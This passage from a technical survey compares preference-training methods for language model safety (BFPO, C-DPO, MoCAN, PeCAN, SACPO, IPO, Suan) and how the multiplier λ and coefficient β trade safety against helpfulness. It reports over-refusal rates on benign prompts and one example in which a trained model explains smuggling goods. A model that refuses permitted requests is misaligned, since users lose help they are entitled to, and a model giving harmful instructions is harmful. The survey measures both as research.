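Zhang and colleagues also applied BFPO to Zephyr-7B-beta, a chat model from 2023, using only 1,500 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the model. The harmless ratio rose from 62.9% to 88.8% and the win rate from 11.0% to 14.4%. DPO on the same data reached 74.4% and 13.1%. The same classifier supplied the safety flags for training and later scored the result, so the model may have learned that classifier's particular standards.

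The shift α directly controls the trade-off. Raising it lowers the targets for pairs with a safe winner and makes the targets for pairs with an unsafe winner more negative. At α = 0.9, the target for two safe responses falls from 50 to 10. All the ordinary helpfulness data consists of such pairs, so it provides a much weaker training signal.

| α | Win rate | Harmless ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.6% | 87.4% |
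| 0.3 | 14.1% | 91.7% |
| 0.5 | 13.3% | 95.2% |
| 0.7 | 9.0% | 96.3% |
| 0.9 | 7.2% | 96.7% |

Up to α = 0.5, the model became safer with almost no loss in win rate. From 0.5 to 0.9, it gained 1.4 points of safety but lost nearly half its win rate. Small differences in this table mean little, because a separate run with α = 0 reached 92.9%, well above the result for 0.1.

Raising the coefficient τ to 0.1, which shrinks all targets tenfold, reduced the win rate to 6.4% and the harmless ratio to 81.5%, so τ did not trade safety against helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues relate τ to how well training converges and warn that other settings, such as the learning rate, need adjusting along with it.

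They also changed the targets for mixed pairs while leaving the others at ±50, which is the closest equivalent in BFPO to varying Δ. Raising these targets from ±100 to ±250 barely changed the harmless ratio, which went from 95.2% to 95.5%, but lowered the win rate from 13.3% to 9.0%.

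## Treating safety as a constraint: multipliers and training in two stages

SafeDPO and BFPO put safety into the labels of individual pairs. Several methods from 2024 instead keep the constrained problem of Safe RLHF, which limits how harmful the trained model can be, but solve it with DPO-style losses rather than reinforcement learning. A single weight on harm, λ, then sets the trade-off. The methods differ mainly in how they find λ and how many training runs they need.

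### A limit on average harm

The problem is to

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to average cost + d ≤ 0.

Here r is the helpfulness reward, and c and d are the cost and strictness from Safe RLHF. SafeDPO sets a much stronger constraint by banning every unsafe response, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the resulting problem as hard to solve with neural networks.

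Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a refusal with reward 0 and cost −1, and harmful instructions with reward 1 and cost 3. If the model gives the instructions with probability p, its expected cost is 3p − (1 − p), so a limit of d = 0 allows p to be as high as 25%. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability and β is small, the optimal model sets p to 25%, because the instructions earn more reward. A ban on harmful responses would require p to be zero.

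The average also runs over prompts, so if answers to ordinary questions have costs well below zero, adding more such questions to the prompt set allows more harm in answers to the dangerous ones. Kim and colleagues object that even small violations can be serious where safety is critical.

### λ as the price of harm

As in Safe RLHF, a penalty with weight λ takes the place of the limit. With the drift term written out, the objective is

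J(π, λ) = average of r − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · (average cost + d), with λ ≥ 0.

This is the Lagrangian. For a fixed λ, the term λ · d is a constant, so maximising J means maximising the average of r − λc minus the usual penalty on drift. That is ordinary RLHF with a combined score, and the first step of the DPO derivation gives the optimum directly:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y))/β) / Z_λ(x).

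λ is the number of extra points of reward a response needs to offset one extra point of harm. In the two-response example, the instructions score 1 point higher on reward and 4 points higher on harm, so their combined score minus the other response's is 1 − 4λ. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the two responses equal probability, the optimal model behaves as follows.

| λ | Probability of the instructions | Average cost |
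|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.995% | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 0.277 | 25% | 0.0 |
| 0.30 | 12% | −0.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.005% | −1.0 |

The right multiplier for d = 0 is about 0.277. A lower multiplier breaks the limit, and a higher one gives up reward that the limit allows. The probabilities change so abruptly because β is small and there are only two responses. Over many varied prompts, the change would be more gradual.

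Let D(λ) be the highest value of J that any model can reach at a given λ. This dual function is convex, and its slope is −(average cost of π_λ + d). Its lowest point is therefore where the model just meets the limit, or at λ = 0 if the model meets the limit without any penalty. If some model satisfies the limit with room to spare, as one that refuses everything normally would, the minimum of D equals the best value of the constrained problem. However, the slope depends on the average cost of π_λ, and finding that cost seems to require training π_λ.

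### Constrained DPO: retrain for every λ

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, accept this expense. Their method, C-DPO, works in rounds:

1. Before the first round, score both responses of every pair with a fixed reward model and a fixed cost model.
2. In each round, make the response with the higher r − λc the winner and train with the ordinary DPO loss.
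3. Let the trained model write four responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and average their costs.
4. Set the new λ to the old λ + 0.04 · (average cost + d).
5. After 15 rounds, keep the model with the highest average reward among those that met the limit.

Suppose harmful instructions have reward 6 and cost 8, and a refusal has reward 2 and cost −6. The reward gap is 4 and the cost gap is 14, so the refusal wins once λ exceeds 4/14, or about 0.29. SafeDPO would make the refusal the winner regardless of the gap in helpfulness, whereas C-DPO does so only when λ is above that threshold. At λ = 0, C-DPO trains on helpfulness labels alone. At a very high λ, the lower-cost response wins every pair, which amounts to DPO on harmlessness labels.

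In theory, each label should be drawn at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. At λ = 0.3 the refusal in this example leads by only 0.2 points, so it would win 55% of comparisons. To save computation, Liu and colleagues always pick the response with the higher score. A lead of 0.2 then produces the same label as a lead of 20, and a change in λ affects training only if it changes which response scores higher in some pairs. The proof that C-DPO finds the constrained optimum does not cover this shortcut.

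They tested C-DPO on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, using 15,000 pairs from BeaverTails and a limit of zero on the average cost. λ started at 0.5 and settled near 0.4. The table gives averages over five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts, with the reported spread of the costs in brackets.

| Training | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 (± 19.72) |
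| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 (± 18.63) |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 (± 10.14) |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 (± 12.41) |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 (± 16.70) |

C-DPO kept more reward than Safe RLHF, although the Safe RLHF model was trained from a different starting model, Alpaca-7B. The two scoring models that labelled C-DPO's training pairs also graded its answers, which favours C-DPO over methods trained on other signals.

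The spread of costs matters more for safety than the average. If the spread is a standard deviation and the costs are roughly normal, about 49% of responses at λ = 0.4 had a cost above zero, against 22% at λ = 1. Liu and colleagues call the λ = 0.4 model optimal, which is true given the limit they set. But when a user in one of their examples asks how to smuggle goods across a border, that model explains how, while the λ = 1 model turns to licences and customs declarations.

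### Finding λ first: MoCAN and PeCAN

C-DPO needs a full training run for each λ it tries. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that C-DPO's update can also push λ below zero, where the combined score would reward harm. Their alternative uses the formula for π_λ. Since the optimal model is the reference model with its responses reweighted, they can estimate its average cost without training, by taking responses the reference model has already written and weighting each in proportion to exp((r − λc)/β).

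The same idea gives the dual function in closed form:

D(λ) = β · average over prompts of log( average over reference responses of exp((r − λ · (c + d))/β) ).

Minimising this is a convex problem in one variable. The model-based version of the method, MoCAN, therefore has three steps. First, the reference model generates 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a reward model and a cost model score them. An optimiser then finds the best λ from these scores. Finally, MoCAN draws preference labels at random, as the theory requires, using Bradley–Terry probabilities computed from r − λc, and runs DPO once on them. To try a different limit, a developer can reuse the scored responses and repeat only the last two steps.

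Huang and colleagues require the trained model to be safer on average than the reference model by at least b points. Because this limit depends only on the difference between the two models' average costs, adding a constant to all costs on one prompt does not affect it. The method therefore does not need the zero point that Safe RLHF's cost model learns from the safety flags.

This allows a second version, PeCAN, which needs no separate scoring models. PeCAN first trains two models with DPO, one on the helpfulness preferences and one on the safety preferences. Each model's score is β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. PeCAN adds the helpfulness score to λ times the safety score, relabels the pairs by the total and trains a third model on them. PeCAN therefore needs three DPO runs in all, and "one-shot" refers only to the final run.

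The estimate of λ is sensitive to how many responses the reference model writes per prompt. Huang and colleagues found that about 600 prompts were enough for reasonably strict limits, but with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt λ came out too high, particularly under strict limits. This is probably because small samples miss the rare responses that are both safe and helpful, which makes safety seem to require a greater loss of helpfulness than it does. They also prove that errors in the scoring models carry over into the result, with a bound that weakens as the trained model moves away from the reference model.

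Huang and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K with eight limits. The measured gains in safety were close to those predicted from the dual function, though the predictions and measurements used the same cost model. A higher λ made the models safer and less helpful. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, MoCAN had the best trade-off of the methods compared, and PeCAN was slightly worse. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to imperfect training of PeCAN's first two models, whose log-probabilities were poor measures of helpfulness and safety.

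Kim and colleagues got very different results in 2026 when they trained both versions with the published code. They scored both as they had scored SafeDPO, setting the helpfulness of their own reference model to zero.

| Method | λ | Helpfulness | Harmless ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeCAN | 0.15 | 5.35 | 48.4% |
| PeCAN | 1.0 | 0.85 | 87.9% |
| PeCAN | 3.2 | 0.61 | 90.6% |
| MoCAN | 0.1 | 5.97 | 40.5% |
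| MoCAN | 0.5 | 6.51 | 40.1% |
| MoCAN | 0.9 | 6.02 | 45.1% |
| MoCAN | 2.0 | 5.97 | 49.8% |

Increasing λ made PeCAN safer, but the trade-off with helpfulness was poor. Nearly all the change came between λ = 0.15 and λ = 1.0, where the harmless ratio rose by 40 points and almost all the helpfulness gain disappeared. Even at λ = 3.2, PeCAN was less safe and far less helpful than SafeDPO, which scored 4.61 for helpfulness and had a harmless ratio of 96.9%. For MoCAN, a twentyfold increase in λ raised the harmless ratio by only nine points and did not change helpfulness.

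Kim and colleagues do not explain why MoCAN did so much worse than in the original study. MoCAN had learned from the Peking University group's first pair of scoring models, but Kim and colleagues scored the answers with a later pair. Part of MoCAN's earlier success may therefore have been specific to the first pair. This can't fully explain the drop, because GPT-4 Turbo had also judged MoCAN favourably. The comparison with SafeDPO is also not fully controlled, because SafeDPO started from a version of Alpaca with extra fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K.

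### SACPO: helpfulness first, then safety

Wachi, Tran and colleagues, in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, avoid combined scores altogether. Their method, SACPO, trains for helpfulness with DPO and then trains the resulting model for safety, again with DPO. One might expect the second stage to undo the first. In theory it doesn't, and the reason is that an exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials:

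exp((r − λc)/β) = exp(r/β) · exp(−λc/β).

After the first stage, the ideal helpful model π_r is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). The joint optimum π_λ is therefore proportional to

π_r(y | x) · exp(−c(x, y) / (β/λ)).

This has the form of a DPO optimum, with the helpful model π_r as the reference model, −c as the reward and β/λ in place of β. The second stage can therefore use the ordinary DPO loss on the safety preferences, as long as it uses this reference model and coefficient.

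With β = 0.1 and λ = 2, the second-stage coefficient β/λ is 0.05. To check this, take two responses whose costs differ by 1. The extra cost divides the odds of the higher-cost response by exp(λ/β) = exp(20) in the joint problem and by exp(1/0.05) = exp(20) in the second stage. Doubling λ to 4 halves the coefficient to 0.025, so giving safety more weight lets the second stage move further from the helpful model.

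The penalty on drift is what preserves helpfulness. Written out, the second stage maximises

−(average cost) − (β/λ) · KL(π ‖ π_r).

Multiplying this by λ and substituting the formula for π_r gives the average of r − λc, minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), plus a constant. So the reward is still in the objective, inside the penalty for leaving π_r, even though the second stage uses no helpfulness labels.

It follows that the order of the stages should not matter and that the two datasets need not share any prompts. Developers can also check the model between stages. But the argument works only for the KL penalty, because other measures of drift do not produce an exponential that splits in this way.

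It also assumes that the first stage reaches its exact optimum. A real DPO run fits a limited set of pairs and stops early, so the helpful model contains only an approximation of the reward, and the second stage preserves that approximation. Wachi and colleagues bound the effect of such errors by also assuming that reward and safety are linear functions of shared features. Their bound grows like exp(2e/β), where e combines the errors in reward, safety and λ. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 7 for e = 0.1 and about 22,000 for e = 0.5, so the guarantee is of little use unless the errors are tiny. SACPO also does not find λ. Wachi and colleagues considered updating λ during training too noisy and tried several values of β/λ instead.

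### What the two stages achieved

Wachi and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with those the model gave before this training. They measured helpfulness on 129 benign prompts and harmlessness on a separate set of 83 prompts designed to provoke harm, because in early experiments GPT-4 had given safe models higher helpfulness ratings than human raters had. The first stage used β = 0.1, and the values of λ in the table follow from this.

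| Training | Second coefficient | λ | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, first round | – | – | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| DPO, helpfulness only | – | 0 | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| SACPO | 0.1 | 1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| SACPO | 0.05 | 2 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| SACPO | 0.025 | 4 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| SACPO | 0.01 | 10 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| DPO, safety only (β = 0.01) | – | – | 60.5% | 81.1% |

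At λ = 2, SACPO matched Safe RLHF on harmlessness and was 13 points ahead on helpfulness. Raising λ from 4 to 10 reduced helpfulness further without making the model any safer. At λ = 10, the model was hardly distinguishable from one trained on safety alone, so the second stage had undone most of the first stage's training. With so few prompts, the sampling error is around four points for helpfulness and five for harmlessness. The paper reports much smaller deviations, but these measure only how much GPT-4's scores varied when it judged the same responses three times.

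The experiments also allow a test of the claim that order does not matter. Training for helpfulness at 0.1 and then safety at 0.01 should give the same model as training for safety at 0.01 and then helpfulness at 0.1. The win rates were 62.7% and 79.3% in the first case and 67.2% and 80.7% in the second, which is close enough to agree with the theory. (The published table prints 0.05 twice for the reverse order, so the second pair of figures rests on reading the last row as 0.1.)

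In theory, lowering the coefficient of the helpfulness stage in the reverse order should make the model more helpful, since it gives helpfulness more weight. At low coefficients, the helpfulness win rate instead fell to 63.8% at 0.025 and 42.8% at 0.01, below that of the untrained model. Wachi and colleagues suggest that optimisation errors or the model's limited capacity may be responsible, but they have no definite explanation.

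The choice of loss for the safety stage also mattered. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains on single responses marked good or bad rather than on pairs, worked well for helpfulness when DPO followed for safety. When KTO was used for the safety stage, the harmlessness win rate never rose above 53%. Both losses have the same formula for the optimum, so this difference comes from how training proceeds.

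### P-SACPO: averaging the weights

Wachi and colleagues propose P-SACPO to avoid a training run for each λ. It puts the helpful model through the safety stage with a deliberately high λ, here 10, then averages each weight of the resulting safer model with the corresponding weight of the original helpful model. The merging ratio q is the safer model's share of the average.

| q | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, harmlessness |
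|---|---|---|
| 0 (helpful model) | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| 0.25 | 79.8% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 78.7% | 65.1% |
| 0.75 | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| 1 (safer model) | 62.7% | 79.3% |

At q = 0.75, the merged model kept most of the safer model's harmlessness and lost only about three points of helpfulness. Linear interpolation between the two original models' scores would have given 66.8% and 71.7%. The merged model also beat SACPO trained at λ = 2 on both measures, and outperformed an average of two models trained separately for helpfulness and safety.

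The Lagrangian gives a partial reason to expect merging to work. Averaging the two models' log-probabilities with shares 1 − q and q, then normalising, would give exactly the optimal model for λ = 10q. Merging averages the weights instead, which approximates this only as far as log-probabilities change linearly with the weights. Even a perfect approximation would only match what training at λ = 7.5 should achieve, so the formula doesn't explain why merging beat direct training. Merging may have done better because averaging undoes some of the damage from the very low coefficient in the safety stage.

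Kim and colleagues later scored the two released models on their own benchmark. SACPO had a harmless ratio of 89.6% and a helpfulness score of 2.80, while P-SACPO had 85.5% and 3.88. Both were close to Safe RLHF in safety but less helpful, so SACPO did not show the clear advantage it had in the original study. The benchmark measures both qualities on the same mostly dangerous prompts, whereas Wachi and colleagues had tested helpfulness on benign ones. SafeDPO scored higher than both models on each measure.

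The order was reversed on the benign prompts of XSTest. SafeDPO refused 12.4% of them, fully or partly, compared with 2.4% for SACPO and 1.2% for P-SACPO. SafeDPO answered all of the unsafe prompts harmlessly, and the other two about 85%. Kim and colleagues think a limit on the average leaves some probability on borderline responses, which prevents over-refusal but lets some harm through. However, DPO on harmlessness labels had similar results without any constraint. It refused 4% of the benign prompts and was nearly as safe on the unsafe ones. How strongly a method trains on mixed pairs may matter more than whether it was derived from a limit on the average or from a ban.

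### Later versions of the constraint

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly kept the limit on average cost but changed how λ is used. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to reinforcement learning but replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed weight, which penalises the model only when a batch's average cost is above the limit. In an ideal constrained problem, any fixed weight above the correct λ works, so the developer no longer has to find λ exactly. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still updates the multiplier but caps it at a maximum value, and uses the Peking University group's cost model to measure harm.

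*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) finds λ as MoCAN does, by solving a convex problem in one variable, but applies the combined score while the model is answering, without changing its weights. In the simplest variant, best-of-N, the model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest combined score. λ corresponds to the solution of the average-cost problem for best-of-N, but is only a heuristic for methods that steer the model token by token. Best-of-N gave the best results of the inference-time methods tested and came close to models fine-tuned with direct preference losses, but it requires generating and scoring several responses for every request.

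## Regularisation strength: what beta controls and what it does not

The multiplier λ sets how much helpfulness a model gives up for safety. The other coefficient in these losses, β, is supposed to set how far the model may move from its reference model. OpenAI's developer guide to DPO gives the usual description, in which β lies between 0 and 2, high values favour the model's previous behaviour, and low values favour the new preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a rule of thumb of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for safety training that must not damage other abilities. The usual description is accurate when annotators disagree about which response is better, but not when a rule makes the safe response win every time, as in much of safety training.

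### When annotators disagree

Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses, and a share p of them prefers the winner. The average DPO loss is then

−p · log σ(u) − (1 − p) · log σ(−u).

Its slope with respect to u is σ(u) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(u) = p. Solving for u gives u = logit(p), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). Since u is β times the relative shift in log-probability, the best shift is

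logit(p) / β.

With p = 0.75, logit(p) is log 3, or about 1.1, so the best shift is about 11 at β = 0.1 and 2.2 at β = 0.5. Ideal training therefore multiplies the odds of the winner over the loser by 3¹⁰ (about 59,000) at β = 0.1 and by 3² = 9 at β = 0.5.

In the first numerical example, β determines whether training reverses the model's preference. The reference model was 148 times more likely to write the loser than the winner. With the same votes, ideal training at β = 0.5 would leave the model 16 times more likely to write the loser, while ideal training at β = 0.1 would make it about 400 times more likely to write the winner.

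Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, found the same effect in a real model. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 general pairs scored by GPT-4, using values of β from 0.1 down to 0.005. The sign of u was correct on 72% to 77% of held-out pairs at every setting. But the share of pairs in which the model gave the better response the higher probability rose from 43.5% before training to 49.5% at β = 0.1 and 70.4% at β = 0.005. At the default of 0.1, training had shifted the model towards the better response in most pairs, but the worse response was still more probable in about half of all pairs.

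### When the safe response always wins

As p, the probability that people prefer the winner, approaches 1, logit(p) grows without limit. If everyone prefers the winner, the best shift is therefore infinite whatever the value of β, and the ideal model gives the loser zero probability. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) first circulated this argument in 2023, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They tested it on a toy problem with three possible responses, ranked from best to worst by one label for each pair. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top response at every regularisation strength they tried.

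Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous even if annotators would have disagreed. A few more labels may not reveal the disagreement, because if 80% of people prefer a response, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. On helpfulness data, conflicting labels on similar pairs can still make the model behave as if the preference were not unanimous. Safety flags produce far fewer of these conflicts, because SafeDPO makes the safe response the winner whenever a pair contains one safe and one unsafe response. Similar pairs of this kind conflict only when a flag is wrong.

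Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think RLHF suffers less from this problem in practice. An explicit reward model would also need an infinite reward gap to fit unanimous labels, but developers regularise the model, which keeps the gap finite. The penalty on drift therefore still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection. The theorem that DPO and RLHF share an optimum does not rule out this difference, because their proof assumes that a best-fitting set of finite rewards exists.

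With unanimous labels, the learning rate, the number of steps and the stopping point limit drift. β still affects how fast the model moves. In a simplified model, one unanimous pair is trained alone with plain gradient descent, and the relative shift grows at a speed equal to the gradient weight β · σ(−u).

| β | Shift after 100 units of time | After 1,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 218 |
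| 0.1 | 4.4 | 21.8 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 11.0 | 20 |

A low β makes each update smaller, but it also delays the point at which the updates fade. The model with the highest β therefore moves furthest early in training, but the one with the lowest β later overtakes the others. In practice, training usually uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales updates and so largely cancels the constant factor β, removing most of the slow start at low β. Which β moves the model furthest thus depends on the optimiser and the length of training.

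### IPO: a target that stays finite

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the Bradley–Terry reward, which has no upper bound and can outweigh any penalty on drift. Their remedy, IPO, drops this reward. It maximises the probability that the model's response beats one from a fixed comparison model, minus a coefficient times the drift. The coefficient, here κ, plays the role of β. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always counts for something. The loss for one pair is

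L = (u/β − 1/(2κ))²,

where u/β is again the relative shift. The target of 1/(2κ) arises because each pair enters the calculation twice, once in each order. With the winner first the target is 1/κ, and with the loser first it is 0. The shift that minimises the sum of the two squared errors lies halfway between. At κ = 0.01 the target is 50, which is the value BFPO uses for two safe responses.

If a share p of annotators prefers the winner, the best shift for IPO is (2p − 1)/(2κ). The table compares it with the best shift for DPO.

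| Share preferring the winner | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.5 | IPO, κ = 0.1 | IPO, κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 9.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Going from 99% to 100% agreement removes DPO's limit on how far the model can move from the reference model, but hardly affects IPO. In the toy problem, IPO stayed close to the reference model when κ was high, as intended.

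IPO controls only the gap between two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that each response's own probability can still move far from the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also acknowledge that if the data compares only two of three possible responses, infinitely many models minimise the IPO loss, because nothing fixes the probability of the third.

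*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) shows with a small example that DPO has this weakness too. Two annotators disagree about whether response A or response B is better, and response C never appears in the data. A model that writes A half the time and B the other half minimises the loss, but so does a model that always writes C. On a dangerous request, C could be a refusal, a harmful answer that no annotator has seen, or gibberish.

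### Over-optimisation and the useful range of β

When labels conflict, β behaves more like its textbook description. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, small and old by present standards, to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, each with seven values of β, and measured the final drift and GPT-4's preference for the model's summary over a human one. Drift clearly depended on β for all three losses.

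As drift increased, the win rate first rose and then fell. This is over-optimisation, where a model keeps improving on its training objective while its real quality declines. Researchers already knew it from RLHF, where the language model learns to exploit errors in the reward model. Runs with a weak constraint often produced their best model within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. IPO drifted less than DPO at the same setting and was less prone to over-optimisation, particularly in the largest model.

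Neither the training loss nor u's accuracy in ranking the pairs predicted the win rate well. A developer who monitors only these two metrics would therefore struggle to choose when to stop training, and early stopping is one of the few limits on drift that remain when labels are unanimous.

The theoretical paper *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) concludes that DPO needs a large β to avoid over-optimisation. But a large β also keeps the model close to the reference model even where the data supports a change. The paper proposes replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily and so works with a smaller coefficient.

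Experiments on helpfulness have mostly favoured fairly low values of beta. Liu, Liu and Cohan scored their models by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and also trained Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023.

| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 10.5% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | degenerate |

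The best β was 0.01 for one model and 0.02 for the other, and Tulu 2 fell below its starting point when β went from 0.02 to 0.01. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO's score dropped from 72.3 at β = 0.1 to 64.9 at 0.5 and 58.6 at 0.8. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) also found that too large a β could hurt and that 0.1 worked consistently across its models and tasks. So 0.1 is a reasonable default for helpfulness, though often not the best value. None of these sweeps measured how β affects safety and over-refusal together.

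### Suan: regularising each response separately

Cherednichenko and Klypa released Suan in September 2026. Because they doubt that training reaches the theoretical optimum, they designed the gradient first and then worked out the matching loss. It has two terms. The first teaches the preference:

L_P = −log σ(log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) + m), with m = 1 in the main experiments.

This term contains neither β nor the reference model. A pair's weight depends only on how the model currently ranks the two responses. If the winner has a log-probability of −60 and the loser −55, the weight starts at 0.98. If the model already favours the winner by 5 in log-probability, it starts at about 0.002. Ordinary DPO would give both pairs the same starting weight. Unlike SafeDPO's Δ, which increases a pair's weight, the margin m reduces it, so the pair stops affecting training sooner.

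The second term holds the model near the reference:

L_R = log cosh(½ log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)]) + log cosh(½ log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]).

Log cosh is zero at zero and rises in both directions, so the regularisation term L_R penalises a response for becoming either more or less likely than it was under the reference model. The full loss is L_P + β · L_R, and the pull on each response towards the reference model never exceeds β/2. Cherednichenko and Klypa capped this pull because the pull of the usual KL estimate grows with distance from the reference model and can dominate training.

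In one state from the first DPO example, the winner rises by 2 and the loser falls by 8, while in another the winner falls by 6 and the loser falls by 16. The relative shift is 10 in both, so DPO gives them the same loss. Suan's preference term doesn't distinguish them either, but with β = 0.1 its second term adds 0.37 to the loss in the first state and 0.96 in the second. IPO has no such term, because its loss also depends only on the relative shift.

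Suan's β still controls the size of the shift when the safe response always wins. Suppose, as a simplification, that training could adjust the two log-probabilities independently. For the pair that starts at −60 and −55, the best relative shift is 9.3 at β = 0.01, 7.0 at 0.1 and 5.3 at 0.5. For DPO it would be infinite at all three. Suan seems not to be very sensitive to β, since a fiftyfold increase reduces the shift by less than half. Like the other losses, Suan regularises only the responses in the dataset.

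Cherednichenko and Klypa compared the losses on their eight model families, using models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Six of the models date from before 2025. After SFT, they trained with each preference loss for one epoch on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. The table gives simple averages over the eight models. Attack success combines results on four sets of malicious prompts, and quality combines a small judge model's scores, from 1 to 5, on three sets of general instructions.

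| Training | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.05 |
| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 3.98 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.69 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.70 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.16 |

Suan is clearly better than IPO here, with less than half the attack success, similar over-refusal and slightly higher quality. Whether it is better than DPO depends on priorities, because Suan let through about twice as many attacks but refused far fewer benign requests, only about an eighth as many on OR-Bench. DPO was safer on average in all four attack tests, although Cherednichenko and Klypa call Suan's safety state-of-the-art. SafeDPO's low attack success is weak evidence of safety, because some of its models wrote very poor answers. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, the average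 score was 59.0% after SFT, 57.7% after Suan, 54.6% after DPO and 49.9% after SafeDPO.

The comparison favours Suan because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its m and β but ran DPO, IPO and SafeDPO with the default settings from their original papers. They tuned Suan on Llama 3.1, using three of the tests that also appear in the main results. The choice of m made little difference, since attack success stayed between 9.8% and 12.3% for values from 0.5 to 3. But they did not search for a better β for DPO or a better target for IPO on any of the eight models. IPO's default settings happened to suit Llama 3.1, where its average attack success was 10.8% against Suan's 8.9%, and it refused slightly fewer benign prompts. On Gemma 2, the same settings left attack success at 34%. Tuning IPO for each model might therefore close part of the gap.

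Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Llama 3.1 with DPO, SafeDPO and Suan at the same β values and published the results only as curves. At β = 0.01, the quality of DPO's answers collapsed, so its attack success rate there was meaningless as a measure of safety. Changing β did not predictably limit how far DPO or SafeDPO moved the model from the reference. With Suan, each increase in β brought the model closer to the reference, and at every value tested the model was more helpful and over-refused less than the models trained with the other two methods.

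This differs from the 2024 summarisation experiments, in which β did control DPO's drift. The labels are a likely reason. Cherednichenko and Klypa built their DPO pairs from the safety flags, which would make the safe response win by rule, whereas the Reddit labels reflect human taste. The models, training method and learning rate also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels. Cherednichenko and Klypa cite Liu, Liu and Cohan for the claim that DPO peaks near β = 0.1 and degrades near 0.01, but in Liu, Liu and Cohan's results one model did best at 0.01 and the other at 0.02.

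During Gemma 2 training, the probability of the winning responses fell sharply under DPO and SafeDPO, an example of likelihood displacement. Under Suan, it stayed much closer to the reference model's, as one would expect from a term that acts on each response separately.

### Sweeps that point in opposite directions

Few recent studies vary β and report both safety and some measure of answer quality. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) does, using DPO to train a small "policy patch" for an existing model. Its results on toxic language conflict with the usual interpretation of β. The paper measures fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns the text a higher probability.

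| β | Toxicity rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0.24 | about 10.8 |
| 0.3 | about 0.12 | about 13.2 |
| 0.7 | slightly lower | above 14 |

In one paper, raising β made the model safer and less fluent, as if it had moved further from the reference model. The paper therefore describes β as the strength of the preference signal, which is almost the reverse of OpenAI's description. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) also treats a larger β as more intense training. In its experiments, truthfulness and length-controlled scores both fell as β rose.

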